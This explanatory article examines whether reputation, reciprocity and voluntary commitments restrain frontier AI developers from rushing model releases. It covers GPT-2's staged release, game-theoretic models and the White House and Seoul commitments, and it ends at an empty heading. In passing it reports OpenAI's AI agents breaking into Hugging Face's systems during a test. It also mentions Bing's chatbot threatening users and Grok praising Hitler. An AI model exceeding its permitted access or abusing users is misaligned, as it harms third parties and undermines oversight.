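# Whether reputation and reciprocity restrain AI developers from releasing models under competition

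## Release decisions, norms and the ways norms are enforced

In a release decision, an artificial intelligence (AI) developer chooses when to make a new model available, to whom, and in what form. Some developers withhold a model or release it in stages because they fear misuse or accidents. Others release a model as soon as it works, and a company that waits may fall behind them. This choice matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. People disagree about whether anything other than law makes these companies wait, and much of the dispute concerns norms, which are shared expectations about conduct that no court or agency enforces.

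### Forms of release

Forms of release differ in how much a developer can control or take back afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four broader forms cover most of that range: use by the developer's own staff, limited release to selected users, public access through the developer's servers, and open weights.

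Giving a model only to staff is a release decision, even though the model never leaves the company's machines and the company can switch it off at any time. Staff gain its abilities, and run its risks, before anyone outside has examined it. Outsiders may not even know it exists.

In a limited release, the developer gives the model only to selected users. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off any of those users. But Solaiman points out that users can share a login or a screen, and that people who hold a copy of the model can send the files to others.

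Public access usually means a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer keeps the trained parameters, or weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used that name for this controlled, arm's-length use. He argued that it works best through cloud services, where the developer can restrict what people do with the system and stop them from altering it to get round the restrictions. The developer can also log activity, cap requests or close the service. But it cannot take back the answers people already have or undo the public demonstration that such a model is possible.

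Open weights are the form of release that nobody can reverse. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy, run and alter them, and remove safety controls such as content filters, though few people own the hardware needed to run a very large model. A leak has the same effect as publication. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened.

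Staged release combines these forms over time. The developer releases a model to gradually wider groups or in increasingly capable versions, and runs checks between stages.

How much harm a release does is a separate question from how hard it is to reverse. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning which parts of a system are available and to whom, from access, which also depends on people's resources and on how usable the system is. An easy interface can let malicious people with little computer literacy use an open or a closed model, including some who could do nothing with the weights alone.

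Developers must also decide when to release a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) notes that these frameworks cover whether to deploy a model but not when. The paper models the timing decision as a game in which the developer first fixes its release schedule, and then a defender and an attacker race to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The attacker starts with an advantage, since a working exploit takes fewer steps than a patch that must pass tests and reach users. That advantage remains if the developer releases the model to both sides at once or withholds it from both. Giving the defender early access narrows it but delays the public launch. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in this way in 2026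 to repair 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. The paper's result is theoretical, and its capability figures came from a panel of language models. It also assumes that the developer counts the defender's welfare as part of its own payoff, since otherwise the developer in this model would have no reason to wait.

### Who punishes or blocks a breach

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the best-known release schemes, including Solaiman's and Shevlane's, all describe a developer's decisions about its own interface. Norms are one way other people's expectations can influence those decisions.

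Before 2019, language researchers had a strong norm of publishing their work. Google published its language model BERT in full in late 2018, as researchers in the field generally did, although no law required it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, described this open culture as a social incentive for private companies to publish as much as possible.

Reputation enforces norms when a developer that breaks them loses customers, staff, investment or political goodwill. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, lists loss of reputation among the reasons for a company to invest in safety. It also gives grounds to expect this pressure to be weak in AI. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for the safer one. Much of the harm also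 falls on people who are not customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

Developers enforce reciprocal norms against one another. Each holds back only while the others do, and punishes a breach by no longer holding back. This punishment falls on the public as well as on the offender, and the company that inflicts it may be glad to be free of its promise. Askell and colleagues describe the underlying situation as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all took care, but each believes it is in its own interest to take less. They think cooperation is more likely when companies trust one another, when the shared gain from care and the shared loss from carelessness are both large, and when a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one.

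A court or an agency can punish a breach of the law even when customers are indifferent and every rival has done the same. In 2019, Askell and colleagues found few laws aimed at AI, and they warned that good rules would require regulators to understand the technology in detail.

An enforced technical limit is a control in software, hardware or access that blocks an action regardless of the person's intent. Examples are a cap on requests and storage that prevents any single employee from copying the weights alone. The limit does not punish anyone, and it restrains only people who cannot remove it. A developer that can switch off its own filter on the day a rival launches has restrained its users but not its own release decision.

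### GPT-2

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to replace the norm of full publication. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It published a paper and a version about 8% of the size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to keep the first group of publishers small and give the field time for discussion.

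In February 2019, OpenAI set no timetable for releasing the full GPT-2 model. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters, up from 124 million in the first. (It first reported these sizes as 345 and 117 million.) A version with 774 million followed in August, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full release to 5 November. Over those nine months, four research institutions studied the model as partners. One group, at Cornell University, found that 72% of readers in one cohort judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*.

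Academic researchers on language mostly reacted badly to OpenAI's February announcement. The next day, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported common complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no motive for withholding it except media attention. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, objected that the policy would hurt students and poorly resourced academics and do little to stop malicious people from copying the model. EFF objected more to the procedure. OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before academics could test it, and had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them. It had also borrowed the phrase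 "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where researchers keep a flaw secret only until the vendor has repaired it, but no vendor can repair a society's exposure to fake news. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* called the decision justified. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied for OpenAI that the company was not confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones.

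By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size version. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published a full-size replication, though neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reports results close to OpenAI's on most datasets. The students justified the release by arguing that many others could do the same and that such models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

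Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his replication of GPT-2, but decided against it after talking to researchers. His model also turned out to be poor. In *Addendum*, a note on its quality, he reported that it scored 109.47 on a standard test of word prediction, where GPT-2 scored 8.63 and lower is better. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, but he still withheld it, partly because publishing it would have undermined his argument for restraint.

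When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers found the full model's text barely more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale), so releasing it seemed to add little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output, which was too little for the detector to be used on its own. The lack of strong evidence of misuse also does not show that the delay prevented any. OpenAI had monitored public forums, where a state's intelligence service would not appear, and it would�have found the same lack of evidence if the model had never been very dangerous.

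*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's longer account of the case, says that the effect of one publication decision often depends on the decisions of others. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon anyone else would publish a similar model, and afterwards it could seldom find out how far a replication had got. This makes reciprocal enforcement hard, because a developer cannot respond to a breach it does not know about.

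### When a norm constrains a release

A norm constrains a release only if the developer would otherwise have released the model earlier, more widely or with fewer safeguards. Nobody can observe what the developer would otherwise have done, so the evidence is always indirect. A delay alone does not show that a norm was responsible, because several ordinary causes can produce the same delay.

| Other explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
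|---|---|---|
| Law | The delay affects only countries where a rule applies, or ends when an agency gives approval | The developer waits just as long where no rule applies |
| Security | The developer is repairing a known breach or improving its protection of the weights, and releases when the work ends | The developer publishes the weights itself |
| Scarce computing power | Waiting lists and usage caps; a launch soon after new data centres open | Users run the model on their own machines |
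| Unfinished product | Poor or unstable results; the released model differs from the one first shown | The developer later releases the same model unchanged |
| Publicity | Journalists see the model before researchers do; no testing happens during the wait | The wait outlasts the attention, and testing fills it |

The best evidence for a norm is a case in which a developer said it would release a model, then changed course after others objected. It is also useful to compare how the same developer, or similar ones, handled similar models before the norm existed. A company's own statement of its reasons is weaker evidence, because citing caution makes it look better than admitting a shortage of chips.

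Most of the alternative explanations for GPT-2's delayed release do not fit the facts. Hardly any law applied, and the model was complete in February, when OpenAI published its test results. OpenAI eventually released the weights, so neither the cost of running the model nor a general wish to guard the weights explains the wait. Publicity is still a possible motive. It fits the early access for journalists, but it does not fit well with the nine months of partner research or the last part of the delay, when OpenAI kept to its schedule although other groups had already released larger models. Keeping to the schedule also counts against reciprocity as the motive, because a developer that waits only while others wait would have stopped waiting in August. But OpenAI lost no sales by waiting, because it was giving GPT-2 away.

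OpenAI would probably have published sooner without its worry about misuse, as Google had with BERT. But the norm at the time was to publish, and critics were punishing OpenAI for breaking it, so an existing norm did not cause the delay. OpenAI was following its own charter from the year before and trying to start a new norm, so evidence that the new norm took hold has to come from other developers. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of their model Grover and explicitly adopted staged release. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a version equal in size to the GPT-2 and Grover models already public. Leahy's reversal is the clearest evidence, because he had announced that he would publish, though his model could have done little harm. The Brown students knew of the same expectation and published anyway.

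Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common over the following years, especially at large companies, while groups founded on openness, such as the research collective EleutherAI, kept publishing everything. Concern about misuse could explain the shift at large companies, but so could a wish to keep valuable technology from competitors. Solaiman lists misuse, competition and intellectual property among the reasons for withholding parts of a system.

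## What a developer gains by releasing first

OpenAI did not sell access to GPT-2, but frontier developers now sell access to their models, so a late launch costs them money. A norm of waiting can restrain them only if it outweighs that loss.

### Why waiting is costly

Customers often stay with the first good product they adopt. A programmer who has built software around one company's model must redo part of the work to switch to another. Askell and colleagues describe such switching costs as a general advantage of moving first. The first company can also secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do, and spread its research costs over more products. Early sales help it raise money for its next model.

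The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), argued that a frontier model earns most of its money soon after release. Developers recover a large part of the training cost in the first few months, he wrote, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that profitable period.

The safety work costs little by comparison. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a thorough programme of tests would cost about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of what its author expected GPT-6's training to cost. People working at AI companies told him the true figure was nearer 1% of the training cost, mostly because of complexity, staff time and delay.

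A developer that withholds a model from the public can still let its own staff use it, and so keep its lead in research while losing sales. It loses more if its staff have to wait too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that his company had at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A CNN report on the essay, carried by Scripps News, quoted him on "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially.

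Moving first is not always an advantage. Askell and colleagues point out that a later entrant can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Some economists think these benefits usually outweigh those of being first. The argument about racing assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues present it as a pessimistic scenario rather than a forecast.

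### ChatGPT and the responses to it

Anthropic had a version of its model Claude before OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" on 30 November 2022. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held this version back for roughly six months. He said the company was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

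Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but had let the public try it only in limited demonstrations. On 6 February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, presented a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Both products embarrassed their makers within days. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February. In mid-February Microsoft capped the length of Bing conversations because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users in long ones.

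If Amodei's account is right, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first and the race began anyway. But Amodei runs the company, and his account makes it look good. His words are also consistent with a more ordinary explanation, that the product was unfinished because Anthropic did not yet know how the new technology behaved. The loss was not permanent either. According to Scripps News, Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on the day it joined the stock market in November 2026, before settling at around $1.3 trillion. However, one company's recovery is not enough to establish how often late entrants recover.

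### How long a lead lasts

The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the highest score, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it the longest, for 98 days.

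The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but that figure counts models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. By Epoch AI's dates, a succession of OpenAI models held the top spot from April to October 2025, so OpenAI's lead as a company lasted almost six months or longer. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error.

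Amodei gave a similar picture in his November essay, which announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a race. StanislavKrym (2026), a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, quoted the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei had a reason to make his company's sacrifice look large, but the index broadly supports him. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.6 points every six weeks. That is more than the 0.3-point gap in June 2026 between the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic, which scored 161.3 and 161.0, although the uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so nobody could say with confidence which model was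 better.

Short leads also reduce the reward for rushing. A developer that waits seven weeks may miss a model's whole time at the top, but that time is only a few weeks. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, cites a fall from 26% to 6% in the top model's edge over the others. If that is the right measure, he argues, the market is no longer winner-take-all, and the money goes to companies that build useful systems around their customers' data.

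### An example with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that would be safer after a few more months of work. Each can wait or release early. The numbers below are illustrative profits in arbitrary units.

| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 16 |
| A releases early | A 16, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

If developer B waits, developer A earns 10 by waiting and 16 by releasing early. If B releases early, A earns 2 by waiting and 6 by releasing early. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Even if neither is reckless, both release early and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had waited.

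Suppose that an early release brings a penalty of 7, perhaps in lost customers or a fine. If B waits, A earns only 9 by releasing early, which is less than the 10 it gets by waiting. So if both wait, neither gains by releasing early. For this to hold, the penalty has to exceed 6, the difference between the 16 A would earn from an early release without a penalty and the 10 it earns by waiting.

The penalty's effect also depends on when it applies. If every early release is penalized, as under a law that a regulator enforces consistently, A would earn −1 by joining B in an early release and 2 by waiting. Waiting is then best whatever B does. But customers and journalists may punish a company only if it releases early alone, and forgive early releases when the whole industry makes them. In that case, two developers that both release early still earn 6 each, and one that waits alone still earns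 2. Both waiting and both releasing early are then stable outcomes, and A should wait only if it thinks the chance that B will wait is above 80%. (At exactly 80%, either choice earns 8.4 on average.) A reputational norm with this weakness can hold for years and then fail quickly once one developer begins to doubt that another will wait.

The example covers a single release. Real developers meet again with each new model, so a rival can answer an early release later on.

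### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues analysed a table of the same kind, with letters in place of numbers. In their paper a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safe and responsible development, which can include delaying a release. Each of their five conditions for cooperation corresponds to a change in one quantity in the example:

- high trust: a higher probability that the other developer will wait;
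- shared upside: more than 10 each for waiting together;
- low exposure: more than 2 for waiting alone;
- low advantage: less than 16 for releasing early alone;
- shared downside: less than 6 each when both release early.

Trust between developers depends on how much they can see of one another, and in 2026 they could see little. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the Anthropic delay, one reader asked whether anyone could tell a real pause from the normal gap between two training runs. Another replied that a whistleblower would come forward if such a public claim were false. Rival developers have the same difficulty telling the two apart, and more at stake. Outside assessors working inside the companies might reduce that difficulty, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with some. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that visibly trusts another gives it reason to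 trust back, and visible distrust has the opposite effect.

A developer that delays a release is highly exposed to competitors, since it can lose its place at the front in six weeks. If US developers all waited together, they would lose less to each other but would be just as exposed to Chinese developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and by at least four. A joint delay of six weeks would use up about a fifth of that average lead.

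The evidence on advantage is mixed. Askell and colleagues expected close competition to make cooperation harder, because a small head start can then decide who leads. That describes 2026 well. The top model's lead is small and short-lived, which reduces the gain from releasing first, as DeLong's argument implies. But developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and if this works well, a lead of a few weeks could grow instead of disappearing. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model in this way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Such a rule would reduce the advantage of finishing first without delaying any sale.

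Nobody has convincingly estimated how much developers gain collectively from waiting. Waiting gives them time to fix faults, and it may keep governments from closing markets to them. Ball noted that the data-centre boom assumes customers worldwide, not just a hundred companies chosen by the US government. Developers therefore have a common interest in remaining trusted, though each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

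The shared downside has become easier to see since 2019. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scripps News reports that the incident raised doubts about the pace of the whole industry. But a worse shared outcome cannot by itself make both developers wait. If the payoff for two early releases falls from 6 to 0 in the example, A prefers to wait when B rushes, since waiting yields 2. When B waits, A still prefers to release early, which yields 16 instead of 10. One developer will therefore probably release early while the other waits.

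### Release timing as a preemption game

Developers also choose how long to wait, which a two-option table cannot show. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats this choice as a preemption game, in which each side may act early to stop the other from acting first. The paper is a preprint without journal review, and its author marked it "preliminary and incomplete".

Two firms start work at the same moment. The quality of each firm's model rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a ceiling. The harm that a model does to society falls as its quality rises. The firm that releases first gets a fixed share of the market, always more than half, and the other gets the rest. If they release together, they split the market equally. Money earned later is worth less. A firm that releases at time *t* therefore earns

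profit = e^(−*rt*) × value of the model at time *t* × market share,

where *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future money.

In Qi's worked example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market and *r* is 0.1. A firm without competitors would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, when its model has reached 91% of the highest possible quality. A planner who also counted the harm to society would wait until 2.64. If two firms both plan to release at 2.40, either can raise its share from 50% to 70% by releasing slightly earlier, with almost no loss of quality. The other can respond by releasing earlier still. This continues until 70% of the market with an unfinished model is worth no more than 30% with a finished one. They reach that point at 0.38, when quality is 32% of the maximum.

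Qi's formula does not support the conclusion that both firms release at 0.38. A firm whose rival releases at 0.38 would earn about 0.15 by releasing at the same moment, and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and taking the smaller share. The game therefore leads to one rushed release and one late one. Qi's main evidence is that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all released models between 12 and 24 November 2025. Competition may well have caused that cluster, but the evidence is weaker because the game does not predict it.

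Qi finds that the first release comes sooner when the first-mover advantage is larger or when there are more firms, though each additional firm matters less than the one before. Qi also finds that a larger first-mover advantage shortens staged releases, because a developer that serves only a small group leaves the rest of the market to others. A slower firm may publish open weights to weaken the leader's hold on customers, and a leader that expects this has a reason to release sooner.

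Qi also compares ways to slow the firms down. A minimum quality standard works in the game because no firm can profit by going below it. A compulsory waiting period helps if firms can keep improving a model while they wait. If they must stop improving it once they announce it, the waiting period makes matters worse because they race to announce.

Voluntary promises have no effect in the game unless they are credible. With credible promises, both firms wait until 2.40, and society gets almost the full benefit of the ideal standard. But Qi's proof assumes that a firm cannot release early once it has promised to wait, which describes an enforced limit better than a norm. Under a norm, the firm can still break its promise. In the worked example, releasing just before a rival that waits until 2.40 raises a firm's profit by 40%, from 0.36 to 0.50, so a punishment would have to cost the firm more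 than this gain to deter it.

The assumption that better models do less harm is the most doubtful part of the game. It fits faults such as false answers, which more work can correct, but not skill at hacking or designing pathogens, where a more capable model can do more damage and the developer may need time to build safeguards rather than improve the model. Market shares in the game depend only on who releases first, so a lead of one day is worth as much as a lead of one year. Each firm releases only once. Qi allows for reputation and legal liability in an extension, but in the basic game a firm loses nothing when its model causes harm.

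### When a hurried release costs money

Real companies can lose a great deal from a bad release, and competition may then favor careful companies. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from speed, do not neglect safety to win. They thought the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market together make those companies bear more of the cost of an unsafe product. Such costs would lower the payoff of 16 in the example with two developers.

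Amodei believes the labour market already has some of this effect. He writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but accepts that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". He gives no figures, and he is describing his own company's strategy.

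Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced its six-week delay on 30 November 2026. Shareholders may have valued the added security, or may have thought the delay would cost the company little, since it still had its existing models to sell. Other news could also have moved the price. Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and Amodei's essay called for laws that would bind his competitors.

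Alphabet's loss in February 2023 is the larger example, but investors were reacting to a visible mistake and to the threat from Microsoft, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a hidden danger. Despite the loss, Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, only six weeks after the faulty advertisement.

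## Reputation as a constraint on release

Investors punished Google in February 2023 for an error that anyone could check. Safety promises are usually harder to check, and a developer that breaks one may lose very little. Reputation can delay a release only if the developer has made a clear promise, outsiders can see when it breaks that promise, and the people it depends on care. Their response must also harm the developer more than an early release would benefit it.

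### How large the loss must be

Let *p* be the chance that outsiders discover a breach, *L* the loss if they do, and *G* the gain from releasing early. A developer that cares only about money keeps its promise when

*p* × *L* ≥ *G*

Suppose an early release would bring in an extra $300 million, and being caught breaking its promise would cost the developer $1 billion in lost customers, staff and political goodwill. The developer keeps its promise only if *p*, the probability of being caught, is at least 0.3 ($300 million divided by $1 billion). If outsiders would notice only one breach in five, the expected loss is $200 million and an early release is profitable. At that rate of detection, *L*, the loss from being caught, would have to be at least $1.5 billion to deter an early release.

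The example assumes that the offender bears the whole loss. But people who follow AI only loosely may blame the whole industry for what one company does, as some did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If five companies share the $1 billion loss equally, the offender loses $200 million even if exposure is certain. That is less than the $300 million it gains, so no value of *p* is high enough to deter it.

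| Companies sharing the blame | Offender's loss if exposed | Lowest *p* that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 million | 0.3 |
| 2 | $500 million | 0.6 |
| 3 | $333 million | 0.9 |
| 4 | $250 million | none |
| 5 | $200 million | none |

The other four companies lose $800 million between them for something they did not do. They therefore have a reason to expose the offender, so that the public blames it alone. But each of them would also bear only a fifth of the blame if it committed a breach itself.

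Nobody can measure *p* or *L* well, and some managers care about safety for its own sake, so the condition will not predict a particular release. It is useful for identifying which quantity was too small when a developer broke a promise.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments included having people inside and outside each company attack its models to find dangers (red-teaming), guarding unreleased weights, and reporting publicly on what the models can do.

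These commitments barely covered the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies had not explained how red-teaming results would affect deployment, or how they would decide whether to publish weights. A company could find a serious danger, report it and still release the model without breaking a promise. The July text also covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leader had promised nothing about its next model. The September text instead compared each new model with the same company's previous best.

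In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase quoted from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed it had done what the phrase described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

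The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it signed a year after the first companies and so had much less time to publish.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 23%. The abstract gives 17%, which is the average if the data company Palantir scores zero, but the full table gives Palantir all three indicators for this commitment. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but many earned those points because they made no such products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also serves as advertising, but only five published safety evaluations.

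These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but does not disclose its methods, perhaps for good reason, scores zero. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A low score therefore does not prove a breach, but it does mean that outsiders could not have detected one, so *p* was close to zero for much of what the companies had promised.

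### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The thresholds were due before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

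Publishing a document by a certain date is an easy promise to check. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked it that February and found that most of the original 16 companies had not fully kept it. Its press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy carried as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still showed six companies, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, as having published nothing. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. METR found conditions for halting a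 deployment in nine of the twelve published frameworks, but none in those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia, although refusing to deploy above the threshold was central to the commitments they had signed.

Publishing a framework is also weak evidence that its content is strong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are partly natural in a young field. But a company that copied every leading practice already in use at its peers would have scored 54%, so most of them could have promised far more without devising new practices.

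### Gemini 2.5 Pro and promises without a date

A system card, which Google calls a model card, is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. It is the main way outsiders can learn, when a model is released, whether the company has kept its promises about testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It described the release as experimental and said a card would follow when the model became generally available. Within a week, it opened the model to free users of its app. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

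In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. This defence depended on their vague wording. Companies had agreed to be open about their testing but had not set a date for each report or defined deployment. OpenAI had used a similar gap that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model.

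The episode brought Google some weeks of bad press and a letter five months after the launch. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, and Google kept the model on the market throughout. The criticism may have affected later launches, since Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro together with its model card in February 2026. But a California law on frontier models had taken effect by then, so reputation may not have been the cause.

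A company earns most of a model's revenue soon after release. If it publishes the model's safety results 22 days late, it has already had much of the benefit of releasing early.

### Grok 4

xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, had published a draft framework in February 2025 and set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version. It missed that deadline, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The finished document, the *Risk Management Framework* of xAI (2025), bears the date 20 August, more than three months after the company's own deadline and about six months after the one set at Seoul.

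Between those dates, on 10 July, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model, without a system card. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that other leading companies had published cards late but had usually published something. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Marks worked for a competitor, and a rival's staff gain by drawing attention to a breach. This is one way that blame shared among developers can shift to one of them.

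By 11 August xAI had opened Grok 4 to all users for free, with usage caps, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI opens Grok 4 access to free tier* (2025). xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) was last updated on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch. Public criticism may have prompted the company to publish the card, but it did not stop xAI from widening access first.

Grok 4's launch is a useful test of the condition because exposure was certain. Anyone could see on the day that there was no model card, so *p* was 1, and xAI should have waited if it expected to lose more than it gained by releasing without one. It would also have given up fairly little by waiting, since by Hendrycks' account it had already run the tests and only needed to write them up. If he is right, xAI apparently expected to lose less by skipping the card than it would have lost in a few weeks' sales. If the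 tests were incomplete, xAI would have given up more by waiting, and the breach was more serious.

xAI had little reason to revise that estimate after the launch. Days before it, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologized only after Grok 4 was out. Willison (2025) wrote that such mistakes "do not build developer trust" and noted the missing model card, but also that the price was competitive. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI and three of its rivals. The department must have negotiated xAI's contract before the launch, but it still went ahead with the announcement.

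A year later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 without a model card, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*. It may have published one later, as it did for Grok 4. But the company would probably have had a card ready at launch if the criticism of 2025 had done it much harm.

### Companies as judges of their own promises

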